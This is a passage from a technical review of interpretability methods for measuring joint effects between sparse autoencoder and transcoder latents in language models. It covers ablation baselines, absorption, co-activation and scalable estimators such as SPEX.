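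The most thorough study of SAE errors is *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, by Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024). They collected about 247,000 activations from Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models and tried to predict the error from the activation with a linear map. The map explained between 15 and 72 per cent of the variance of the error vector, depending on the SAE. A linear prediction of the error's squared length explained 70 to 95 per cent of its variance.

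Much of the error can be predicted from the activation, so holding the error fixed is somewhat artificial. If the model had never computed A's content, the error would probably have been different too. The error may also contain some of A's own contribution. Engels and colleagues found that reconstructions from Gemma Scope, a public set of SAEs for the Gemma models, are about 10 per cent shorter than the original activations. If an SAE understated a true contribution of 0.6 by a tenth, removing the latent would take away 0.54 and leave 0.06 in the error. Shrinkage accounts for only part of the predictable error, though, since the predicted error points in a noticeably different direction from the activation.

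Larger dictionaries reduce the reconstruction error but don't eliminate it. In the middle layers that Engels and colleagues studied, the part of the error that a linear map can't predict stayed about the same size as the SAEs grew, provided the number of active latents per token stayed fixed. Large SAEs also had their biggest errors on mostly the same tokens as small ones. So if the treatment of the error matters a lot on a token, it will probably still matter a lot there with a larger dictionary.

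The two parts of the error also seem to differ in kind. Engels and colleagues trained a new SAE on each part. The SAE trained on the linearly predictable part left about 54 per cent of the variance unexplained, compared with 59 per cent for the SAE trained on the rest, and its latents were somewhat easier to interpret. They take this as evidence that the predictable part holds more of the latents that the original SAE failed to learn. If so, it is also more likely to hold potential players missing from the game. But the differences are modest and come from splitting the error of a single SAE.

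Both parts of the error affect the model's predictions. Using SAEs for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues added each part back to the reconstruction and found that it restored lost prediction quality roughly in proportion to its size. The effect of removing error also depends on where in the model the SAE is applied. When Marks and colleagues removed the errors of residual-stream SAEs from their circuits, performance fell sharply, while removing only the errors at MLP and attention outputs reduced it less.

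Researchers have debated whether SAE errors are unusually harmful. As Engels and colleagues recount, Wes Gurnee found in 2024 that replacing an activation with its reconstruction hurt a model's predictions more than a random change of the same size. In later experiments by others, this gap disappeared when the random change pointed along the difference between two real activations. The errors may therefore be no worse than other realistic changes of that size, but they are still enough to alter v.

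Newer work suggests that the size of the reconstruction error alone is a poor guide to its effect. *ReSAE* (2026) removes a linearly predictable part of the activation before training SAEs. When these SAEs replaced the activations at several layers of Pythia-1.4B at once, they preserved the model's predictions better than ordinary SAEs did, despite explaining less of the variance. *ScopeSAE* (2026) reports an SAE whose reconstructions lead to better predictions than the original activations. It attributes the gain to dropping the part of the error that is perpendicular to the gradient of the prediction. The part parallel to the gradient carried useful information, and adding it back lowered the cross-entropy loss by a further 0.111. A researcher who drops such an error gets a slightly better predictor, but it differs from the model under study. An error perpendicular to the gradient can also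 still matter for joint effects, because these depend on how the gradient changes when latents are added or removed.

### What an absent latent is replaced with

So far an absent latent has had an activation of zero. More generally, latent i can take any reference value rᵢ when it is absent:

h(S) = h − Σ (fᵢ − rᵢ) dᵢ, with the sum again over the latents in N that are not in S.

Zero-ablation sets rᵢ to 0, and mean-ablation sets it to the latent's average activation over some set of prompts. A third method takes rᵢ from a contrasting prompt, such as "The teachers" for "The teacher". To find circuits, Marks and colleagues use contrasting values when they have pairs of prompts and zero when they have single prompts. To test a finished circuit, they use the mean for each token position.

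In the running example with the error kept, the choice alone can remove the joint effect:

| Contribution when absent | v(none) | v(A) | v(B) | v(AB) | Second difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero for both | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Mean of 0.2 for both | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Contrasting prompt: 0 for A, 0.6 for B | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0 |

In the last row, B is equally active on both prompts, so removing it changes nothing and it can't interact with anything. The same is true of individual effects in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), where only latents whose activations differ between the two prompts get a nonzero attribution score. That still left about 10,700 to 31,100 latents per example in its experiments. A contrasting prompt is good for finding what makes the model treat two prompts differently, but it hides any dependence on what they share.

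The second row reflects a more general pattern. If the readout is smooth and the edits are small, the second difference is approximately

(f_A − r_A)(f_B − r_B) · d_Aᵀ H d_B

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the readout with respect to the activation. Halving both edits halves the individual effects but divides the joint effect by about four. This fits a check by Ma and colleagues, in which halving the removed contributions brought behaviour closer to additive in eight of nine settings. Interaction scores from zero-ablation and mean-ablation are therefore not on the same scale, even for the same prompt and the same latents.

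Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, argue that replacing a component's value deletes information about the input and may also insert misleading information, which they call spoofing. To reduce spoofing, they replace the component with the constant that least disturbs the model's output on average. They compared ablation methods on the attention heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small, using the indirect object task. For the median component, their method caused only 11 per cent as much damage as zero-ablation and 33 per cent as much as mean-ablation. They conclude that spoofing accounts for most of the effect measured with the older methods.

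These figures are for individual effects of whole components, and latents may be less vulnerable. An attention head rarely outputs zero, whereas most latents are zero on most tokens, so it is normal for any one latent to be absent. It is unusual for the 16 most active latents to be absent all at once, however, and about 60 per cent of all coalitions lack at least eight of them. Some of the interaction in those coalitions could come from the model's response to an unfamiliar activation.

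Li and Janson's method is also hard to apply to a game. The best constant for one component depends on which others are absent, and finding a new one for every coalition would take too much computation. It would also make a second difference harder to interpret, because the replacement for A would change whenever B was removed. Fixing one constant per latent in advance avoids both problems, but that constant is no longer optimal for every coalition.

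The evidence on mean-ablation is mixed. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) cites earlier objections that it can produce unrealistic activations and remove variation the model relies on. In the paper's own early experiments, however, mean-ablation gave more complete circuits than patching in values from other prompts, which made it easier to find circuits that scored well but were less satisfying on inspection. For latents, zero at least has a fixed meaning, whereas a mean depends on the prompts used to compute it.

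### Transcoders and cross-layer transcoders

With a transcoder, the same game takes place at the output of an MLP. If y is the MLP's true output and zᵢ the transcoder latents' activations, then

y(S) = y − Σ zᵢdᵢ, with the sum over the latents in N that are not in S.

The error again stays in place, so the full coalition reproduces the model. Removing a latent doesn't change the MLP's input, so anything already in the residual stream still reaches later layers directly. If the error is left out, y(S) is the transcoder's constant term plus the contributions of the retained latents, and the full coalition is the model with its MLP replaced by the transcoder.

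When the players belong to different layers, a researcher who removes an earlier one must also decide whether to recompute the later ones. Suppose latent A is in an early layer, latent B is in a later layer, and B is active only because of what A writes. A adds 0.3 to the output directly, and B adds 0.7 when it is active. If the researcher removes A and recomputes B, B's activation falls to zero, but if the researcher freezes B at its original activation, B still adds 0.7.

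| Treatment of B | v(none) | v(A) | v(B) | v(AB) | Second difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recompute | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Freeze | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |

The 0.7 in the first row is A's effect through B. Recomputing therefore turns a chain of latents into a positive interaction, even if each link in the chain is linear. Freezing removes such chains, so any remaining interaction comes from the rest of the model combining the two contributions nonlinearly. If the researcher also freezes every other later MLP output, the attention patterns and the normalization denominators, the logits become an affine function of the contributions, so every joint effect on them is zero.

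Recomputing is the right choice for predicting what an intervention will do to the model, but the researcher also has to decide how to handle the error. One option is to run the real later MLP on its new input and subtract only the contributions of absent latents, so the error changes with the input. The other is to add the original error to the transcoder's new output. Both options agree with the real model when every latent is present, but only the first follows it when some are absent.

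Removing a latent is more complicated in a cross-layer transcoder because one latent writes to the MLP outputs of several layers. Removing a layer-3 latent A means subtracting a separate contribution at layer 3 and at every later layer. If the real MLPs recompute their outputs after the earlier subtractions, this can remove the same effect twice. Suppose A adds 1 to the output of the layer-3 MLP, and the layer-4 MLP adds 1 in response. A cross-layer transcoder could represent both with A alone, writing 1 to each layer. If the researcher subtracts A's contribution at layer 3, the real layer-4 MLP no longer adds its 1, so subtracting A's layer-4 contribution as well makes the layer-4 output too low by 1.

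One way around this is to hold the MLP outputs up to a chosen layer at their original values, minus the contributions of absent latents, and let the model run freely afterwards. Contributions to later layers must not be subtracted, since the real MLPs there already respond to the edit. The held layers can't react to the removal, so v depends on the cut-off. With a late cut-off, chains between latents in the held layers disappear from the scores, as they do in the frozen game. With an early one, the edit leaves out much of what the dictionary attributes to the latent and relies on the real MLPs to produce that part of the effect.

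## Latents that are active only in some contexts

A researcher can only remove a latent that is active, and almost none are active on any one token. In the largest CLT that Ameisen and colleagues trained for Claude 3.5 Haiku, an average of 235 latents out of 30 million were active per token. They form about 27,500 pairs, out of the 450 trillion in the dictionary. If all latents were equally common and independent of each other, a given pair would be active together on about one token in 16 billion. Latents aren't independent, but most pairs will probably still never be active together in any sample of practical size. The players in the game are the active latents, so they differ between prompts, which makes it hard to combine the scores into one statement about a pair.

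### Choosing the players for each prompt

Ma and colleagues select the 16 most active latents for each prompt separately. With zero-ablation, leaving out inactive latents doesn't affect the results. If latent i has an activation of zero, v(S with i) equals v(S) for every coalition S, so every second difference involving i is zero. Leaving i out doesn't change the scores of other pairs either, because all four indices weight each dividend by the size of its set, not by the number of players. Leaving out active latents can change the scores, because those latents are then never ablated in any coalition.

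A zero of this kind gives no information about how the model would combine the two latents if both were active, so it is better to record such pairs as missing than as additive in a table of pair scores.

Mean-ablating an inactive latent raises it to its average value, which adds some of its direction to the activation. The amount is tiny for a rare latent, but the score is no longer guaranteed to be zero.

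Even small changes to a prompt can change which latents are included in a joint-effect measurement. In *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, Mei and Ma (2026) altered 1,000 prompts in six ways that kept the underlying request the same, such as adding an irrelevant sentence, wrapping the request in a format or editing the punctuation. Using 27 SAEs from eight language models, they measured which latents' activations repeatedly changed in the same direction. In all 27, changes to the context or format affected latents more than local edits to the wording did. Two versions of one request could therefore have different lists of most active latents, and a pair of latents with a large score on one version might have no score on the other.

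### Latents that other latents suppress

An inactive latent can matter because something is keeping it inactive. Ameisen and colleagues found a circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku in which "can't answer" latents promote declining a question and latents for known entities suppress them. To explain why the model answers a question about a famous person, or invents an answer about someone else, a researcher needs to know why the "can't answer" latents stayed off. An attribution graph omits these latents by default because it contains only active ones.

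Whether an interaction score can detect suppression depends on how it handles later latents. Suppose a known-entity latent K suppresses C, a "can't answer" latent in a later layer. Without K, C would turn on and add 2 to the logit of a refusal.

| Treatment of C | v(none) | v(K) | v(C) | v(KC) | Second difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze at its original activation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
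| Recompute | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | −2 |

In the frozen game, C is always zero, so it can't interact with anything. In the recomputed game, removing K while letting C activate produces the refusal, and the pair gets a score of −2. Removing C from the intact model has no effect in either game, so a search that ranks latents by their individual effects would never select C.

The researcher must still include C among the players in the recomputed game, and C is one of about 30 million inactive latents. Ameisen and colleagues narrowed the search by comparing pairs of prompts, in which one named a known person, such as Michael Jordan, and the other an unknown person, such as the invented "Michael Batkin". They then focused on latents that were active in at least one prompt of each pair. This method works when the researcher already suspects what the model is distinguishing, but it gives up some of the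 open-ended exploration that attribution graphs otherwise allow.

They also suggest looking for latents that are "one ablation away" from being active. A researcher would remove active latents one at a time and note which others turn on. This needs no hypothesis, but it would miss a latent that two others suppress redundantly, because removing only one of them would leave the latent off.

### Averaging over prompts

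Suppose a researcher has a score for the same pair on many prompts and wants a single number. Let q be the share of prompts on which both latents are active, and let μ and σ² be the mean and variance of the score on those prompts. If the score is zero elsewhere, three natural summaries are:

- Signed mean over all prompts: qμ
- Mean square over all prompts: q(μ² + σ²)
- Signed mean over prompts where both are active: μ

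They rank pairs very differently. The table gives three invented pairs, each scored on 1,000 prompts.

| Pair | Signed mean | Mean square | Mean when both are active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common and weak: +0.2 on 500 prompts | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| Rare and strong: +2 on 50 prompts | 0.1 | 0.2 | 2 |
| Changing sign: +1 on 500 prompts, −1 on 500 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The signed mean can be the same for a common weak effect and a rare strong one. It can also be close to zero for a pair whose effect changes sign between contexts, because the positive and negative values cancel. Restricting the mean to contexts where both latents are active fixes only the first problem.

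Some of this cancellation may come from the readout. Suppose two latents jointly push the model towards "are" over "is" on every prompt. If the readout is the logit of the correct verb minus that of the incorrect one, the pair scores positively after plural subjects and negatively after singular ones. If the readout is always the logit of "are" minus that of "is", all the scores are positive. Checking for this first helps avoid wrongly concluding that a pair's joint effect depends on context.

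Squaring the scores before averaging prevents cancellation, but sampling error biases the result upward. If each prompt's score is estimated from sampled coalitions with a standard error of 0.3, a pair with no interaction has an expected mean square of 0.09, more than four times the true value for the common, weak pair in the table. This bias can be corrected by estimating each score twice from separate coalitions and multiplying the two estimates, because independent errors then average out. Squaring also discards the sign and gives most of the weight to a few large scores.

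Conditioning on both latents being active ignores how often a joint effect occurs, so a pair that is active together on only three prompts can rank first by chance. It also excludes every case in which one latent completely suppresses the other. The result also depends on the cutoff for counting a latent as active. As the previous section explained, joint effects shrink roughly with the product of the two activations, so including many weak activations lowers the average. A higher cutoff raises the average but leaves fewer prompts.

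Ma and colleagues compute the pairwise part of their additivity measure from squared Banzhaf scores on each prompt and report its median over prompts. Interactions with opposite signs on different prompts therefore don't cancel, although those with opposite signs on different backgrounds within a prompt still do. Because the latents being scored change from prompt to prompt, the median describes how the most active latents typically combine at that site. It doesn't show whether any particular pair interacts reliably, and it can miss strong interactions that occur on fewer than half of the prompts.

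Mei and Ma faced the same choice for single latents and measured size and direction separately. For size, they averaged the absolute changes in a latent's activation. For direction, they divided the sum of the signed changes by the sum of the absolute changes, which gives a ratio near zero when changes in opposite directions cancel. For pair scores, the absolute value of this ratio would be 1 for the first two pairs in the table and 0 for the pair whose score changes sign.

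Selecting latents for consistency also made their changes easier to predict on new versions of a prompt. In Gemma 3 4B, latents selected for both large and consistent changes moved in the expected direction on 87.6 per cent of new versions, compared with 81.6 per cent for latents selected for large changes alone. In Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 87.1 and 79.4 per cent. Pair scores may behave differently, but a researcher could test them the same way by choosing pairs on one set of prompts and checking the signs of their scores on another.

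### When one latent splits into several

Two dictionaries can describe the same computation with different latents and give different interaction scores for it. Suppose a model produces an effect of 1 only when A and B are both present. In a dictionary with one latent for each, the pair's dividend and Shapley interaction index are both 1. Now suppose a larger dictionary splits A into A1 and A2, and the effect needs A1, A2 and B together. Only the triple has a nonzero dividend, so the interaction is now third-order, and the Shapley interaction index of (A1, B) is 0.5.

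A score of 0.5 for (A1, B) can also arise in other ways.

| With B present | Nonzero dividends | Shapley index of (A1, B) | Shapley index of (A1, A2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 and A2 are both needed | m(A1 A2 B) = 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A1 and A2 each add half | m(A1 B) = m(A2 B) = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Either A1 or A2 suffices | m(A1 B) = m(A2 B) = 1, m(A1 A2 B) = −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

The score between the two fragments distinguishes these cases. If A splits into more pieces and all are needed, each piece's score with B shrinks further. With four pieces, the Shapley index is 0.25 and the Banzhaf index is 0.125. A threshold on pair scores could then discard every part of an interaction that was easy to find in the smaller dictionary.

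Real splits often divide the contexts between latents instead. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found two latents in an SAE for Gemma-2-2B that detect tokens starting with L, one for lowercase and one for capitals. Normally only one of them would be active on a token. Each could keep its full score with B on the prompts where it is active, but its signed mean over all prompts would fall because it would be active together with B less often.

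In a large dictionary, each latent may be active in only a narrow range of contexts. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no latent that was active on all twelve. Latents also became less general as the CLTs grew. Any joint effect involving "say 'during'" would therefore be spread over several latents, each active on only a few prompts.

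Grouping latents can undo a split. If the contributions of A1 and A2 add up to that of A, removing them together changes the activation exactly as removing A did, so treating them as one player restores the score of 1 in every row of the table. Ameisen and colleagues group latents when they draw simplified graphs. On a prompt about an acronym, they merge three latents that respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts, because all three promote the same later latents. They group by hand, which they note is laborious and probably loses information. In a game, the lost information includes any interaction between latents in the same group.

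### When one latent stands for a combination

One dictionary can also combine features that another represents separately. Suppose an effect of 1 occurs only for red circles. If a dictionary has separate latents for "red" and "circle", the pair has an interaction of 1. With a single "red circle" latent, the same model may instead show an individual effect of 1 for that latent and no pair interaction.

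Regrouping can't recover the interaction here, because no coalition removes "red" and keeps "circle". The researcher would instead have to vary the prompt and compare the model's behaviour on a red circle, a red square, a blue circle and a blue square. This gives a second difference over inputs, which doesn't depend on the dictionary.

Ameisen and colleagues find a real case in how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "calc: 36+59=". Some latents respond to an operand ending in 6, and others to an operand ending in 9. Both feed "_6 + _9" latents, which respond to that combination of final digits and promote answers ending in 5. The paper calls these combination latents lookup-table latents.

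Such latents are necessary because a latent's input is the sum of one part from each operand, and the latent becomes active only when that input exceeds a threshold. A latent that detects every sum equal to 5 would have to be active for both 1+4 and 2+3. Its inputs for these two problems add up to the same total as its inputs for 1+3 and 2+4, so if both correct problems exceed the threshold, at least one of the incorrect ones must too. A general "sum is 5" latent therefore can't take its input directly from the operands, and the CLT needs intermediate latents for particular combinations.

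The interaction between the digits now sits in the threshold of the lookup latent. Suppose this latent turns on only when both digit latents are present, and then adds 1 to the logit of the right final digit. The score of the two digit latents depends on how the researcher treats it:

- If it isn't a player and the model recomputes it, the digits have a second difference of 1.
- If it is a player and the model recomputes it, the effect needs all three latents, and the digits' Shapley index is 0.5.
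- If it is a player and stays frozen at its original activation, it has an individual effect of 1 and the digits have no interaction.

Ameisen and colleagues' interventions support the claim that the lookup latents depend on both digits. Suppressing either digit's latents, by reversing the sign of their activations, also suppressed the lookup latents and the later latents for a sum ending in 5, but left the estimate of the sum's size mostly intact. The model answered 98 instead of 95 with the "6" latents suppressed, and 91 with the "9" latents suppressed. Calculating a second difference would also require a run with both groups suppressed.

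It can be hard to tell that a latent stands for a combination. The same researchers first looked at ordinary text examples and mistook a "_6 + _9" latent for one that detects any sum ending in 5. They corrected the label by running all 10,000 problems with operands from 0 to 99, but testing every input is impossible for most language. Before reporting that two latents don't interact, a researcher should check whether a third latent already encodes their combination.

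### Absorption

Training for sparsity can produce a latent that combines features even when the dictionary also has a latent for one of them. Chanin and colleagues describe an SAE for layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B in which latent 6510 seems to detect tokens that start with S. It is active on most such tokens but not on "short", where latent 1085, which detects variants of that word, is active instead. They use the term absorption for cases like this, in which a specific latent takes over part of the role of a general one.

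Removing latent 1085 on the token "short" tests whether the latent carries the letter information. This affected the model's ability to name the first letter far more than removing any other latent did. Once the "starts with S" direction, found with a separate linear classifier, was taken out of the latent's contribution, removing the latent no longer had a significant effect.

Latent 6510 therefore has an interaction score of zero with every other latent on "short", even though the model uses the fact that the word starts with S. Any joint effect that involves the letter appears in latent 1085's scores instead, and a researcher who labels that latent "short" may attribute the effect to the word's meaning.

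Chanin and colleagues showed how absorption arises in a small simulation, training an SAE with four latents on data built from four known directions. When the directions occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. They then changed the data so that direction 1 appeared only when direction 0 did. One latent now represented directions 0 and 1 together, and the latent for direction 0 was inactive whenever direction 1 was present. The SAE could therefore represent both directions with one active latent instead of two, with no loss of accuracy. Because the two latents are never active together, the SAE can't provide a pair score for directions 0 and 1, regardless of how the model uses them.

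Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. Their measure probably underestimates absorption, because it counts only cases where the general latents are completely inactive and one specific latent has a dominant effect. The measure also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, where attention has already copied the spelling information to another token. A wider dictionary reduces reconstruction error, but because of absorption, its pair scores miss more of the model's joint effects.

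### Co-activation and interaction

Co-activation measures how often two latents are active on the same token in the data. Two latents interact if the later computation makes their combined effect on behaviour differ from the sum of their separate effects. A pair can have either property without the other. Two latents that are always active together do not interact if the readout is linear in their contributions. A pair that is active together on only one token in a million can still interact strongly on that token. The known-entity and "can't answer" latents interact because one prevents the other from becoming active.

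In a post on the forum LessWrong, Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom studied co-activation in SAEs for GPT2-small and Gemma-2-2B. For each pair of latents, they divided the number of tokens on which both are active by the number on which at least one is. They linked the pairs with the highest values into clusters. Many pairs occurred together less often than they would if the latents were independent, and some occurred together more often.

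One cluster in GPT2-small has a latent for each day of the week and an eighth that connects to all of them. The eighth looks like another "Tuesday" latent when examined alone, but examining it within the cluster shows that it marks day names without a space in front. A cluster in Gemma-2-2B responds to phrases such as "some of" and "all of", and the relative strength of two latents varies with the quantity described, from "many of" to "almost all of".

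These clusters suggest that some latents are easier to interpret together, but Clarke and colleagues found the clusters from activations alone, without removing any latents. The day and spacing latents could still have additive effects on the output, with one determining the day and the other the format. Clarke and colleagues chose the examples by inspection, so the examples don't show how common such clusters are. The clusters in Gemma-2-2B were generally harder to interpret.

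In GPT2-small, clusters became smaller and less common as the SAEs grew from 768 to about 49,000 latents. Clarke and colleagues suggest that a small SAE may combine a "red" latent with a "circle" latent where a large one has a single latent for red circles. If so, a larger dictionary could show fewer interactions even if the model is no more additive. Anyone comparing dictionary sizes would need to check whether single latents have replaced combinations before concluding that the model is more additive. One way to control for correlations in the data is to train dictionaries on examples where the correlation between concepts is known and adjustable, as *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) does with four concepts.

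Co-activation is still useful for deciding which pairs to test, because a pair that is never active together has no ordinary score to measure. Ameisen and colleagues use it for a related purpose. The fixed weight Vᵢⱼ between two CLT latents can be large even if they are never active together, so they multiply it by a statistic of the activations aᵢ and aⱼ:

Vᵢⱼ · (average of aᵢaⱼ) / (average of aⱼ)

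This removes connections that never operate on real text, and many more of the remaining ones make sense to a reader. But the result depends heavily on the activation statistics. Some pairs with very small weights rank highly because their latents are often active together. A pair in which one latent consistently prevents the other from activating gets a value of zero.

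## Computing interactions when the dictionary is very large

Restricting the game to active latents removes nearly all of the 450 trillion pairs in a 30-million-latent CLT, but it still leaves far too many coalitions to run. With about 235 active latents per token, a 20-token prompt has about 4,700 players, counting a latent once for each token on which it is active.

| Players | Pairs | Coalitions |
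|---|---|---|
| 16 | 120 | 65,536 |
| 235 (one token) | 27,495 | about 5 × 10^70 |
| 4,700 (20 tokens) | 11,042,650 | about 10^1,415 |

The numbers can be even larger when the dictionaries cover every layer. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, the SAEs for the 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B have 425,984 latents in total. On a single example, between 10,700 and 31,100 of these latents get a nonzero attribution score, which gives between 57 million and 484 million pairs.

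An exact index requires a model run for every coalition, which becomes impractical at around 20 players. A single second difference takes only four runs. With all other latents present as the background, these are the intact model, the model without i, the model without j, and the model without either. Pairs share most of these runs, so scoring every pair at one token on this background takes 1 + 235 + 27,495 = 27,731 runs. Scoring every pair across the 20-token prompt takes about 11 million. These scores cover only one of an enormous number of backgrounds, and the Banzhaf index gives that one almost no weight.

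### Fewer players

Treating each group of latents as a single player can shrink the game. Sorting 235 latents into 16 groups leaves 120 pairs of groups. A researcher could group latents by similar decoder directions, by co-activation or by an interaction measure. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) uses an interaction measure to cluster the latents of crosscoders, a related kind of dictionary. The researcher could then split the groups with large scores and test the parts.

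This search fails when effects within a group cancel. Under the Banzhaf index, a two-latent group's score with latent B is the sum of its members' scores with B. If A1 scores +1 with B and A2 scores −1, the group scores 0, so the researcher has no reason to split it. Effects can also cancel in larger groups, although the group's score is then no longer exactly the sum of its members' scores, because joint effects of B with three or more members also count.

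Screening instead works with individual latents but drops most of them before measuring any pair. For example, a researcher could remove each of the 235 latents from the intact model, which takes 236 runs including the baseline, and keep the 16 with the largest effects. This misses any two latents that can substitute for each other. If the output is 1 when either A or B is present, removing only one of them changes nothing because the other remains. Neither latent is kept, even though removing both lowers the output to 0 and their second difference is −1.

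Adding each latent alone to the empty coalition would find this pair but miss a pair in which both latents are necessary. This screen depends on the assumption, which Zheng and Raskutti make for MinShap, that a latent with no effect on a small coalition has no effect on a larger one. A third screen estimates each latent's average effect over random coalitions. The table compares all three.

| When the output is 1 | Drop from removing A alone | Gain from adding A alone | A's average effect in random coalitions | Banzhaf score of AB |
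|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B both present | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| A or B present | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | −1 |
| A and B both present, or D present | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Exactly one of A and B present | −1 | 1 | 0 | −2 |

Removing and adding latents one at a time takes 472 runs in total and detects A in every row except the one with the backup latent D. Averaging over random coalitions detects A in that row too, but misses it when exactly one of A and B must be present, because A's effect is then positive half the time and negative the other half. Together, the three screens cover every case in the table, though a weak average effect may be hard to distinguish from sampling error.

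### Gradients and second derivatives

A gradient screen takes less compute. One forward and one backward pass give the gradient of the readout with respect to the activation, and the same gradient works for every latent at the site. Its dot product with a latent's contribution fᵢdᵢ estimates the effect of removing that contribution. In the Gemma-2-9B example from Guo and colleagues, the latent with the best statistical score had almost no effect, while the one ranked 23rd had a clear effect. A single backward pass closely predicted both results.

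That is evidence only about individual effects. If either of two latents alone can saturate the output, the gradient in the intact model is close to zero for both, so this screen misses the same redundant pairs as single ablation.

Second derivatives estimate joint effects directly. With zero-ablation, the earlier approximation for small edits becomes f_A f_B · d_Aᵀ H d_B, where H is the matrix of second derivatives. Automatic differentiation can compute the vector H d_A without computing all of H, using a few times the compute of an ordinary run. The dot product of that vector with another latent's decoder direction, multiplied by f_A f_B, is A's estimated joint effect with that latent. Covering all pairs at one token takes 235 such vectors.

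This estimate can fail because H describes the readout at one point, whereas removing a latent is a large step. In the earlier example, the readout is max(0, h − 1), A and B each add 0.6 to h, and the reconstruction error adds 0.5. The true joint effect is 0.5. In the intact model h is 1.7, where the readout is a straight line, so the second derivative and the estimate are both 0. Comparing the gradient before and after removing A also gives 0, because the slope is still 1 at h = 1.1. The readout bends at h = 1, and h falls below that only when both latents are removed. Starting from the empty coalition works better here, because adding A raises the slope from 0 to 1, which gives an estimate of 0.6.

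For a smooth readout, the exact second difference equals the average of f_A f_B · d_Aᵀ H d_B over all combinations of partial activation, with A and B each scaled independently between zero and full strength. Evaluating H at several of these points improves the estimate but takes proportionally more compute. This approach fails with sharp thresholds, such as those of recomputed transcoder latents, because the second derivative is zero on either side of the threshold and undefined at it. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) avoids a similar problem by measuring changes over steps of 0.005 instead of taking exact derivatives. It measures curvature along one latent at a time, but a researcher could also use finite steps for pairs.

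### Sampling coalitions

Sampling can cover many backgrounds while keeping all the players. To score one pair, a researcher can draw backgrounds with the probabilities the chosen index prescribes and average the second differences. If these have a standard deviation of 1, 100 backgrounds (400 runs) give a standard error of 0.1. Doing this separately for all 27,495 pairs would take about 11 million runs.

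Using every run for every pair takes much less compute. The Banzhaf score of i and j is four times their Fourier coefficient, which is the average of v(S)uᵢuⱼ, where u is +1 for a latent that is present and −1 for one that is absent. If the mean of v is subtracted first, the standard error of this estimate is at most about four times the standard deviation of v divided by the square root of the number of runs. For example, if v has a standard deviation of 1, the same 1,600 runs give a standard error of at most about 0.1 for every pair.

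With 27,495 pairs, however, some will have large scores by chance. Even if none of them interacted, the largest estimate would be around 0.4. The Shapley interaction index is harder to estimate this way. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound on the index's sampling variance that grows linearly with the number of players for pairs and quadratically for triples.

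Regression can reduce the noise by estimating all the effects together. A model with single and pair effects has 137 coefficients for 16 latents, few enough for Ma and colleagues to fit directly. For 235 latents, it has 27,731 coefficients, and ordinary least squares needs at least that many runs. LASSO, a form of regression that penalises coefficients and sets many of them to zero, can work with fewer runs if most pairs have no effect.

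In *SPEX*, Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) suggest this direct approach when there are not too many players and only small groups interact. They found it usually predicts v better with Fourier products of the u's as terms than with indicators of which players are present. At a single token, a LASSO over all pairs seems feasible, but including triples would add 2.1 million terms, and a 20-token prompt already has 11 million pairs.

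### SPEX: decoding interactions from planned runs

Kang and colleagues designed SPEX to find large interactions without listing the candidates. It assumes that only a small number of Fourier coefficients are large and that each of these involves few players. From the coefficients, a researcher can calculate any of the standard indices. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Sort the coefficients into bins. The researcher draws eight random sets of players and combines them in all 256 possible ways, including a player in a coalition if it belongs to an odd number of the sets in that combination. A Fourier transform of the 256 outputs gives 256 numbers, or bins, each of which is the sum of a different group of the game's coefficients. If few coefficients are large, many bins contain just one large coefficient.
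2. Repeat the runs with some players flipped. Flipping a player means removing it wherever it was present and adding it wherever it was absent. A coefficient changes sign if its set contains an odd number of flipped players. If a bin contains one large coefficient, for the pair AC, then flipping A or C alone reverses its sign, while flipping B, or A and C together, does not.
3. Work out the set from the signs. Flipping one player at a time would identify any set, but would take 235 repetitions for 235 players. SPEX takes its flip patterns from BCH codes, which engineers developed to correct errors in digital messages. With these, 45 patterns are enough for sets of up to five players.
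4. Subtract and continue. SPEX uses three separate ways of sorting the coefficients into bins. Once it has identified a coefficient in one of them, it subtracts that coefficient from the corresponding bins in all three. This can leave another bin with a single large coefficient, so the process repeats until it finds no more.

Noise from small coefficients can make some signs wrong. In the basic version of the decoder, the size of the set plus the number of wrong signs can't exceed five, so it tolerates up to three wrong signs for a pair but none for a set of five. Kang and colleagues use a more tolerant version that also tries changing the least certain signs.

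The total is 3 × 256 × 46 = 35,328 runs for anything from 216 to 466 players, since each set of 256 runs is done once without flips and once for each of the 45 flip patterns. The number of patterns grows only logarithmically with the number of players, so 4,700 players would need 50,688 runs by the same formula.

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on words and sentences. In one test, the players were the words of film reviews and v was the positive-sentiment score from DistilBERT, a small language model. They measured faithfulness as R², the share of the variance in v over random coalitions that the recovered coefficients explain.

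| Words in the review | R² of SPEX | R² of the best single-word method | Coefficients SPEX found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8–15 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 370 |
| 32–63 | 0.93 | 0.68 | 150 |
| 256–511 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 100 |
| 1,024–2,047 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 82 |

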